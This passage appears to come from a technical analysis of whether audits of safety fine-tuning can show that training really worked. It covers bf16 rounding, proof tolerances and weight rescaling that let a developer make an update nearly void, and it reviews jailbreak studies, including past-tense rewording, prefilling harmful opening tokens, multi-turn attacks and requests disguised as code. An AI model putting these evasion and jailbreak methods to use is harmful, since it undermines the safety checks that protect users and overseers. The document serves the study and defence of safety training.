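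The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format. The optimiser adds each update to the master copy and rounds only the copy used for calculation, so small updates can accumulate. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for keeping a master copy.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five language models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. In a typical step, about 99% of the weights in the bf16 copy didn't change. The training still worked because the master copy kept the small updates until they added up to a change large enough to appear in the bf16 copy. An auditor who counted the changed weights after a single step could wrongly conclude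 that the training was having no effect.

Without a master copy, the lost updates are never recovered. In Shiromani's tests on a model with 0.5 billion weights, training without one froze 99% of the weights at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, about 90% at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and 36% to 46% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. At the two lower rates, the same recipe with a master copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far.

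Singh measured what this does to performance in models that control robots. In 9 of 12 public codebases, a default or documented recipe trained bf16 weights without a master copy. (Five of the nine train LoRA adapters at rates where an update as large as the learning rate survives. Singh didn't measure smaller updates there.) Singh then fine-tuned a model called π0.5 with and without the copy, using two seeds for each setting and 500 attempts at robot tasks per run:

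| Learning rate | Success without a master copy | Success with a master copy |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

At the lower rate, the training loss fell to 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it, so the run would have seemed to be going fairly well to a developer watching the loss. The evidence is narrow, since the robot tasks came from a single benchmark, the low-rate models were undertrained even with the copy, and none of these experiments measured refusals. But the rounding works the same way whatever the data, so a safety recipe with a low learning rate and pure bf16 weights would probably have the same problem.

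A developer can also avoid the problem with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated a set of fine-tuning runs on a model with 1 billion weights and changed only the rounding. With stochastic rounding, the best learning rate fell to the best rate for 32-bit training. So a standard's minimum learning rate, if based on experiments in one number format, could be too low for another.

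Rounding the weights for release can also erase the effect of training. A developer might train in 32 bits, prove that the run was correct, and then publish the weights in bf16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) measured this kind of conversion during reinforcement learning. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the converted weights changed per step, and an average weight needed 50 to 200 steps to reach the next bf16 value. A shorter safety run might leave most of the published weights identical to those in the starting checkpoint. The proof should therefore cover the rounded weights.

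If the starting checkpoint is public, an auditor could calculate before training begins what share of the weights an update of a given size can't change. This share depends only on the weights, and Singh's method computes it in minutes on an ordinary processor. For the version of π0.5 that Singh examined, the share was 83% at the default learning rate.

### Tolerances larger than the update

Proof systems approximate some functions, so a verifier may have to accept small deviations from the exact result. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, each new weight only has to fall within a tolerance $\tau$ of the calculated value:

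$$|\theta_{t+1} - (\theta_t + \Delta_t)| \le \tau$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the correct update. If the developer leaves the weight alone, so that $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$, the condition becomes $|\Delta_t| \le \tau$. An unchanged weight therefore passes whenever the update is no larger than the tolerance.

With an update of $10^{-6}$ and a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, a weight could even move backwards by $9 \times 10^{-6}$ at every step and still pass. After 1,000 steps, it would have moved 0.009 in the wrong direction instead of 0.001 in the right one. This follows from the acceptance rule, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. The preprint warns that "loose tolerances weaken guarantees". Whether the problem arises in practice depends on the size of $\tau$ relative to the updates, which an auditor can check by comparing the tolerance with the learning rate at each step.

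A developer who exploits the tolerance departs from the exact recipe, whereas in the other cases in this analysis the developer follows it faithfully.

### Rescaled starting weights

A learning rate has no fixed meaning until the scale of the weights is known, and some parts of a neural network allow that scale to change freely. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and a normalisation layer then subtracts the mean of the result and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying $W$ by 100 multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by 100 too, so the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. For any scale factor $a > 0$, the loss satisfies

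$$\mathcal{L}(aW) = \mathcal{L}(W)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $W$ gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(aW) = \frac{1}{a} \nabla \mathcal{L}(W)$$

With $a = 100$, the weights are 100 times larger and the gradient is 100 times smaller. At the same declared learning rate, the relative change in the weights per step is therefore 10,000 times smaller with plain gradient descent, and 100 times smaller with AdamW, whose step size does not depend on the gradient's scale.

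Language models contain similar symmetries that don't involve normalisation. In each attention layer, the value projection $W_V$ and the output projection $W_P$ are applied one after the other. Multiplying $W_V$ by 100 and dividing $W_P$ by 100 leaves the layer's output unchanged. But if a LoRA adapter is then added to $W_V$, the combined effect is

$$(100\,W_V + BA)\,\frac{W_P}{100} = \left(W_V + \frac{BA}{100}\right) W_P$$

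so the adapter has only a hundredth of its normal effect. Its gradients are also 100 times smaller. In their protocol, Liao and colleagues train adapters on exactly this projection, use plain gradient descent and keep the starting weights private. It seems that a developer could commit to a rescaled model that behaves just like the original and then train it at an ordinary learning rate with almost no effect. This is an inference from the equations, and nobody seems to have tested it. A public starting checkpoint with a known hash would prevent the developer from making the change unnoticed.

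### Why weight distance is a poor measure

Because there are many ways to shrink an update, an auditor might ignore the settings and instead require a proof that the weights moved by some minimum distance. This rule would catch the run with a learning rate of zero and, if the minimum were sensible, the run at $10^{-9}$. But it could also reject effective training, which sometimes moves the weights very little.

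Shiromani measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of openly released language models. Supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15% of their total norm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference fine-tuning, moved them by only 0.01% to 0.1% but still changed the models' behaviour sharply. All of the DPO runs would have failed a rule that required a change of at least 1%.

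To compare updates of different sizes, Shiromani defines an update's leverage as the change it makes to the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, divided by the average change from random updates of the same size. An update with a leverage of 1 changes the predictions no more than random noise of the same size would. Supervised fine-tuning had a leverage of about 5, while the DPO updates ranged from 378 to 22,570.

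The recipe also affects leverage. In one set of DPO runs, Shiromani compared models after their weights had moved the same distance, 0.04% of their norm. Leverage was about 2,200 in the runs with 128 examples per batch and about 500 in those with 8. An auditor who measured only distance would have considered the two groups equal.

Counting the changed weights doesn't show whether training worked either. In a released DPO model with 1 billion weights, 48% of the stored weights were identical to those in the previous checkpoint, even though the training had worked.

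A run can also move the weights a long way without teaching the model anything. If the loss mask excludes every token, the gradient is always zero, so the data have no influence. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a weight decay of 0.05 and 10,000 steps, weight decay still shrinks every trainable weight to which it applies by 4.9%, more than 50 times the relative distance in that released DPO model. Shrinking weights that feed directly into a normalisation layer has almost no effect on the output, for the same reason that rescaling them has none. This example is derived from the AdamW update rule.

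Measuring the change in the model's predictions, as Shiromani does, avoids some of these problems but doesn't measure safety. Shiromani's main results average this change over 51,000 tokens of web, chat, mathematics and code text. That average might barely move if a run changed only the model's answers to a few hundred dangerous requests, but it could move a lot if a run only made the model's chat replies more cheerful.

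## Experiments on learning rate, number of steps and choice of checkpoint

We need experiments to learn how far the weights have to move before a model behaves more safely, though arithmetic can show that a run barely moved them. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a toy model at two learning rates and then attacked the resulting models.

The toy model has about 3 million weights and reads strings of symbols. Some symbols stand for actions, such as "design", and others for things, such as "bicycle" or "bomb". No symbol is unsafe alone, but some combinations are. Jain and colleagues first trained the model to carry out every instruction, then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to output a null symbol, their version of a refusal, for unsafe combinations. They did this with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and with unlearning, which also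 penalises the unsafe answer directly.

They tried three attacks. The first pairs a safe action with an unsafe one, and the second mixes safe and unsafe things. The third swaps in an action symbol that has a familiar meaning but never appeared in the safety data, much like translating a request into another language. The last three columns show how often the model carried out the instruction anyway:

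| Method | Learning rate | Refuses ordinary unsafe inputs | Mixed actions | Mixed things | Unfamiliar symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | $10^{-4}$ | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | $10^{-5}$ | 99.9% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO | $10^{-4}$ | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | $10^{-5}$ | 100% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Supervised | $10^{-4}$ | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
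| Supervised | $10^{-5}$ | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

The six models performed almost identically on ordinary unsafe inputs, so all six would have passed a standard refusal test. Under the first attack, the models trained at the lower learning rate did worse, by more than 24 points with unlearning and DPO.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain all of that gap. For unlearning and DPO, Jain and colleagues also retuned the weight on the unsafe answers, and the weight they used at the lower learning rate was five to ten times smaller. Only the supervised runs differ in learning rate alone, and their gap is 4.4 points. The other two attacks nearly always succeed, and with unlearning and DPO they succeed slightly more often at the higher rate.

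Jain and colleagues also rescaled the update after training. They multiplied the difference between the finished and starting weights by a factor and added the result to the starting weights. With supervised fine-tuning, a factor above 1 made the model more robust to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) without hurting its performance on safe inputs. So the supervised run had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough, even though the model already refused nearly all ordinary unsafe inputs.

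### The first hundred steps

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested real language models every few steps. They took five openly released models of 3 to 9 billion weights and trained them on nothing but refusals of harmful requests in Arabic. The runs updated all the weights, with 32 examples per step and a learning rate that climbed to $10^{-5}$ over the first five steps. The test has 1,254 harmful prompts and 10,823 harmless ones. These are the refusal rates for three of the models:

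| Step | Llama 8B, harmful | Llama 8B, harmless | Qwen 7B, harmful | Qwen 7B, harmless | Qwen 3B, harmful | Qwen 3B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 10.4% | 70.0% | 8.2% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 26.5% | 74.2% | 9.4% | 72.3% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 18.4% | 85.2% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 65.6% | 95.7% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 100% | 93.7% |

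After five steps, the smaller Qwen model had hardly changed. Its refusals of harmful prompts rose by 1.3 points, less than the sampling uncertainty of about 2.5 points, and its refusals of harmless prompts didn't change. Five steps raised Llama's refusals of harmful prompts by almost 13 points. So there is an amount of training below which nothing measurable happens, but it differs between models.

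Even a very small change to the weights can alter a model's behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed within the first five steps, over which the learning rates add up to at most $3 \times 10^{-5}$. With AdamW, that moves a typical weight of 0.02 by roughly 0.15% at most. The learning rates in a run of 100 steps at $10^{-9}$ add up to a total at least 200 times smaller. Zbib and colleagues tested nothing that weak, so the claim that such a run would do nothing still rests on calculation.

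All five models were instruction-trained and already refused 70% to 86% of the harmful prompts. A model that starts with fewer refusals might need more training. Rounding could also explain some of the difference between models, because the recipe specifies bf16 and doesn't mention a master copy of the weights.

Even models with no safety training refuse some requests. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that three models that had only been pre-trained refused 16% to 48% of harmful queries. An auditor therefore needs the starting checkpoint's score as well as the finished model's, or they may credit the training with refusals that the model already made.

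The table also shows that by step 10, Llama has had so much of this training that it refuses every harmless prompt too. That model would pass a rule that set only a minimum dose. When Zbib and colleagues instead trained the five models for 50 steps on a mix of 70% harmless examples and 30% refusals, the models refused 87% to 98% of harmful prompts and 13% to 40% of harmless ones.

These figures count refusals, not harmful answers. Human annotators examined 44 responses to harmful prompts, none of them effective refusals, and judged 25 harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

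### Plain requests and reworded ones

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of settings. They took a Llama model with 8 billion weights that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals. They ran 108 combinations of learning rate ($10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$), batch size (8 to 256) and number of epochs (one to three). The weakest run took five steps at $10^{-6}$ and the strongest took 450 steps at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so the learning rate summed over all steps differed by a factor of up to 4,500.

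They also measured needless refusals for 60 of the combinations. The best balance came from a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a batch size of 8 and two epochs, or 300 steps. This was the lowest learning rate they tried, so a lower one might have worked as well.

Li and colleagues later used those settings to compare ways of selecting data, and used stronger settings for their main experiments. Both sets of experiments include a run on the same starting model with random examples from the same dataset, TRIDENT-Core. Comparing the two runs shows how the unsafe answers changed:

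| Test | 1,200 examples, 300 steps at $10^{-6}$ | 2,400 examples, 150 steps at $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench, plain requests | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| S-Eval, plain requests | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| S-Eval, jailbreaks | 24.3% | 10.0% |

The weaker run looks almost as good as the stronger one on SALAD-Bench's plain requests, but it gives unsafe answers about eight times as often on the jailbreaks. The S-Eval results are less clear because both rates fell by 59%.

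The stronger run also used twice as much data, but that probably matters less than the learning rate. In a separate test on a related dataset, going from 1,200 to 1,800 examples only reduced unsafe answers from 0.85% to 0.70%. But after the stronger run, the model refused 58% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. Li and colleagues don't report this figure for the weaker run.

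Zbib and colleagues found a similar gap with Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. For each model, they chose one recipe that reached about 90% to 93% refusal of harmful prompts in standard Arabic. The same models refused between 35% and 89% of them in Arabizi. The smaller Qwen model gained about 22 points in standard Arabic but only 12 in Arabizi. The automatic judge agreed with human labels 77.5% of the time on Arabizi, compared with 88.7% overall.

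These experiments suggest that models learn to refuse plain requests before they become robust to reworded ones, but none of them measured both over the course of a single run. Li and colleagues came closest by testing plain requests and jailbreaks at each of the 108 settings in their grid, but they present those results as charts and don't discuss which kind of unsafe answer decreased first. More training may not be enough to make a model robust, since Jain and colleagues' toy model still failed against two of the attacks at both learning rates. The variety of the safety examples also matters.

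### Later checkpoints

More training doesn't always make a model safer or more useful. In the runs with 70% harmless examples, the Arabic model ALLaM refused 98% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones at step 50. By step 200, those figures had fallen to 92% and 19%. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 35% to 42%, then fell to 37%. A developer who can release any checkpoint with a valid proof can therefore choose between quite different models from the same run.

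The same thing happens across the stages of a full training pipeline. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights whose developer, Ai2, publishes the data and the intermediate versions. These are the rates of unsafe answers on two benchmarks:

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.0% | 35.4% |
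| Instruct model after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final instruct model | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning model after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning then lowered it, to below the rate after supervised fine-tuning for the reasoning model but slightly above it for the instruct model. On AILuminate, the instruct model's rate doubled after supervised fine-tuning. Each stage used different data and a different objective, so the results don't show what extra steps of one recipe would do. But for the instruct model, a proof covering only the supervised stage would apply to a checkpoint that did better on both benchmarks than the final model.

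A fixed rule for choosing the checkpoint would remove the developer's discretion. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, fixes the seed in advance and always reports the final checkpoint. Zbib and colleagues instead picked, for each model, the run with the fewest needless refusals among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. They chose the runs and reported the results on the same prompts, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. When they repeated the chosen recipes with two more seeds, the standard deviation in refusals of harmful prompts was at most 1.1 points, so a developer would gain little by trying many seeds at these doses.

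Extra epochs may also help less than the added compute suggests. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared three-epoch supervised runs at learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with a six-epoch run at $10^{-4}$. The longer run didn't improve the trade-off between safety and needless refusals, which depended more on the learning rate.

### Settings in ordinary use

Few developers publish enough detail to show what a normal training recipe looks like. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's report on an earlier open recipe, noted that most successful models came with limited information about their data, code or training. Research papers have gaps too. To estimate the cost of training on TRIDENT, Li and colleagues had to choose their own batch size and LoRA settings because the TRIDENT paper gave neither.

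Outside researchers have retrained Ai2's models on its published data and listed their settings. *WildTrace* (2026) did this with the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) with an OLMo 2 model of 1 billion weights. The table sets their learning rates beside those of the safety experiments:

| Source | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
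|---|---|---|---|
| *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| *WildTrace* | $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 2 epochs | $10^{-6}$, 1 epoch | $10^{-6}$, 450 steps |
| Zbib and colleagues | $10^{-5}$, 1 epoch | $5 \times 10^{-7}$, 1 epoch | None |
| Li and colleagues, main experiments | $10^{-5}$, 2 epochs | None | None |

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses a much higher learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for both supervised and preference fine-tuning. The learning rates for preference fine-tuning differ by a factor of 600 across these studies.

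Values of the same hyperparameter may not be comparable across papers. The DPO penalty $\beta$ is 0.1 in Zbib and colleagues' runs and 5 in *WildTrace*, but some versions of DPO sum the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and others average them. For a 50-token answer, a $\beta$ of 5 applied to the average is the same as a $\beta$ of 0.1 applied to the sum. An auditor would have to check which one the loss uses before judging the penalty.

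Safety data can make up a very small share of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces Olmo 3's data mix, with 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO. The safety dataset CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%), so safety data makes up at least those shares. For comparison, Llama changed noticeably after training on 160 refusals and nothing else.

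Ordinary runs can include steps with a learning rate of zero. In the OLMo 2 study, an earlier stage of training had 23,852 updates, and the learning rate reached zero slightly early, so the last 11 updates changed nothing. Banning every such step would reject a normal run, but a rule that only counted steps would treat those 11 like any others.

### One minimum for every model

The evidence suggests that no single minimum learning rate would suit different training methods. A minimum of $10^{-6}$ would exclude Zbib and colleagues' DPO runs, which used half that rate and still changed the models' refusal rates by several percentage points. Llama's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 92.8% to 96.2%, but the smaller Qwen model's fell from 92.8% to 86.1%. So a run can have a clear effect and still make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

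The choice of loss can matter more than the amount of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an experiment in which DPO improved the reasoning model, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the same data made it worse on every evaluation. The experiment tested general performance, not safety.

An auditor can't make a simple correction for model size either. In the refusal-only runs, the larger Qwen model changed faster than the smaller one, but Llama, which is only slightly larger than the larger Qwen, changed much faster than both. The experiments cover five models, none above 9 billion weights, so they can't establish a rule for size.

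Zbib and colleagues updated all the weights in every run, and so did Li and colleagues in their safety experiments. Their learning rates don't carry over to LoRA. Take an adapter of rank 8 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, where $B$ starts at zero and the entries of $A$ start with a typical size of about 0.009, a common default. If the first full-sized AdamW step moves each entry of $B$ by one learning rate $\eta$, a typical weight in the adapted matrix changes by about

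$$0.009 \times \sqrt{8} \times \eta \approx 0.026\,\eta$$

Full fine-tuning at the same rate would change a weight by about $\eta$, roughly 40 times as much as LoRA would. Most LoRA software multiplies the adapter by a separate constant, which Li and colleagues set to 2 in their cost estimate for TRIDENT. A developer could make the adapter's effect negligible at any learning rate by making that constant tiny. These are calculations, and the size of a weight change is only a rough guide to its effect on behaviour, but they show that a minimum for LoRA would need its own experiments.

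Two of Zbib and colleagues' DPO runs on Llama used the same main settings but produced quite different models. The runs differed in the order of the training file, though the software then reshuffled the examples. One model refused 94.9% of harmful prompts and 29.5% of harmless ones, while the other refused 89.3% and 74.8%. Zbib and colleagues ran each version only once and didn't control the final order, so they don't claim that the order caused the difference.

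## Experiments on safety data: amount, breadth and surface refusals

A training run with a sensible learning rate and plenty of steps can still achieve little if its safety examples are too few, too similar or too easy to learn. Existing proof systems can count the examples in a category without revealing them. How much an auditor could conclude from that count depends on how the number of examples affects a model.

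### How many examples

Early results suggested that few safety examples were needed. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers. To make the safety examples, they sampled questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. They trained two LLaMA models and a Falcon model on the mixtures for four epochs, using LoRA and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

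Without any safety data, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions in a manual check. Harmfulness scores from a separate model started to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training mixture. The LLaMA model's general abilities hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, it scored 77.1% on the BoolQ reading test, compared with 77.2% without any.

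But the model trained on 2,000 examples also refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few such prompts.

The figure of 500 to 1,000 examples applies only to plain requests, because Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks. Li and colleagues' runs showed that a model can do well on plain requests and still fail often on jailbreaks. Safety also had little influence on the choice of checkpoint. Bianchi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a validation set of 500 examples drawn at random from the training set. In the run with 500 safety examples, only about 12 of the validation examples would have concerned safety.

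Later work supports their suspicion about lookalikes. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Each response separates the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, answers the safe one in full and explains the concern about the other. They mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 ordinary ones, so safety data made up about a tenth of the mixture, close to the highest proportion Bianchi and colleagues tested.

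They tried this with two kinds of ordinary data. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained only on worked reasoning problems, responded safely to 17% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. Adding the 1,300 examples raised this to 100%, and the model still gave useful responses to nearly all the harmless lookalikes. With the Tulu 3 data instead, the model was already safe on AdvBench, and the new examples raised its rate of useful responses to the lookalikes in another benchmark, OR-Bench, from 45% to 65%.

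These scores are somewhat generous because Zhang and colleagues count a careful partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless requests, so a model that always gave one would score 100% on both. Still, the results show that training on a lot of safety data doesn't have to make a model refuse everything that sounds alarming.

*DataRx* (2026) looks at developers who fine-tune a model for a task and mix in safety examples to preserve its refusals. When the safety examples were chosen at random, the results were highly inconsistent. The paper concludes that the choice of examples matters, as well as whether the developer adds any.

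The effect of more examples is also hard to separate from the effect of more training. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes a test with between 100 and 63,094 preference pairs and a fixed training schedule, and notes that larger datasets generally mean more steps. If a model trained on more data is safer, the extra steps may be part of the reason. Chance is a smaller problem, since the success rate of attacks typically varied by about half a percentage point between seeds with 100 or 200 pairs.

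### Wording, code and conversations

How requests are phrased can change what a model learns from the same topics. Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on the original questions instead of the instructions made from them, and these models followed unsafe instructions more often than the models trained on instructions. A half-and-half mixture of questions and instructions produced relatively safe responses too.

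Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a larger gap with an even smaller change. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests in ten categories as questions about the past. They made 20 rewordings of each request and counted an attack as successful if at least one produced a harmful answer.

GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones. A single rewording was enough for 57% of the requests, so allowing 20 attempts explains only part of the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%, and a Llama 3 model with a cautious system prompt went from 0% to 27%. The rates depend on the judge, and a different one put GPT-4o's rate on the reworded requests at 65%. Rewording the requests in the future tense worked less well, with rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

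All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates say little about current ones. The lesson about training data is more durable, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested what happens when a developer adds the missing examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, all paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They then varied the number of ordinary conversations in the mixture:

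| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Borderline harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Adding the missing examples closed the gap, including for requests that the model hadn't seen in training. The test requests came from the same ten categories, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also refuse requests from a category with no training examples.

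All four fine-tuned models were trained on 394 refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations in their training data ranged from roughly 900 to 19,000. With the same safety data, one model still failed on a quarter of the attacks, and another refused most of the borderline prompts.

Safety training may carry over more easily between languages than between tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies from 2024 in which preference training in English carried over to other languages. They hypothesize that a model represents the same concept similarly in different languages but needs distinct representations for different tenses. Zbib and colleagues found limits to the carry-over between languages when they tested Arabic written in Latin letters.

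The starting model matters too. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained four openly released models on the same refusals and then disguised harmful requests as programming tasks. After training, all four gave harmful answers to at most 0.2% of plain requests. These are the rates for the disguised ones:

| Model | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
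| Llama 2 7B | 49.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.6% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5% | 77.5% |

Refusals learned from the same dataset carried over almost completely in Llama 2 but hardly at all in Mistral. An auditor couldn't have predicted this difference by reading the dataset.

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages, each of which looks innocent. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which already refuse most direct harmful requests. Llama responded safely in 55% of conversations based on AdvBench, and Qwen in 49%. Supervised fine-tuning on safe replies in similar conversations raised Llama's rate to 69%. Llama's rate also rose from 38% to 55% on conversations written by human attackers, which the training data didn't include.

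All of these experiments test what a model writes, not whether refusals learned in chat still work when the model can use tools, for example to send emails or run commands. The disguised programming tasks come closest, but in those the model writes code without running it.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A model can also learn to refuse superficially. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

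They began with base models, which have had no safety training, and gave them 330 harmful instructions. They then supplied the opening words of a refusal and let the model continue from there. The table shows how often the answers were harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
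| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The last opening made the base models about as safe as the versions with safety training, which scored 0% and 2.1% without being given an opening. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining usually go on declining, so they only needed to learn to start with a refusal to look safe on this test.

Released models do seem to rely on their openings. Llama 2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its answers to these instructions. To see how deep the training went, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained models with their base models, using harmful answers that another model had written. At each position $k$, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

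$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. The safety-trained model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's for the first few tokens of the harmful answer and much less after that.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat version continued with harmful content 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Anyone who runs an openly released model can exploit this weakness by supplying the tokens themselves.

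The probability of a harmful answer $h$ shows why ordinary tests miss the problem. It is the probability of the first token, $h_1$, times the probability of the rest given that token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The model then refuses plain requests, but the second factor can stay as high as it was before training.

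### How the loss is spread over a refusal

Training on short refusals encourages this shortcut, because the opening words are the only part that the model finds surprising. Take a hypothetical refusal of 40 tokens, and suppose the starting model gives the tokens these probabilities:

| Tokens | Probability of each | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
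| 3 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 6 to 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.80 |

The total loss is 10.1. The first five tokens make up an eighth of the refusal but account for 82% of the loss, and the first token alone accounts for 46%.

The gradient is somewhat less concentrated in the first five tokens. At each position, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 minus that token's probability. These sizes add up to 3.29 for the first five tokens and 1.75 for the other 35, so the first five account for about 65% of the total.

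If training raises the probability of each of the first five tokens to 0.99 and changes nothing else, the loss falls by 82%, from 10.1 to about 1.8. A developer watching the loss might reasonably stop there.

Further training would reduce the remaining loss, but it wouldn't directly teach the model to recover after it has agreed to help. Each of the 40 probabilities is conditional on the answer so far being a refusal.

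Longer refusals have the same limitation. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from Llama 2's chat version, one of their main examples of a shallowly aligned model.

They also explain why common training methods don't fix this by themselves. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores only for answers it produces itself. Once it almost always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would write after one.

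The numbers in the hypothetical example are invented, but Qi and colleagues measured a similar imbalance in the opposite direction when they trained Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful answers. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and six training steps raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%. Refusals that depend on a few tokens may therefore also be easy to remove.

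### Examples that recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to write the unnatural examples deliberately. Each one contains a harmful instruction $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. Training minimises

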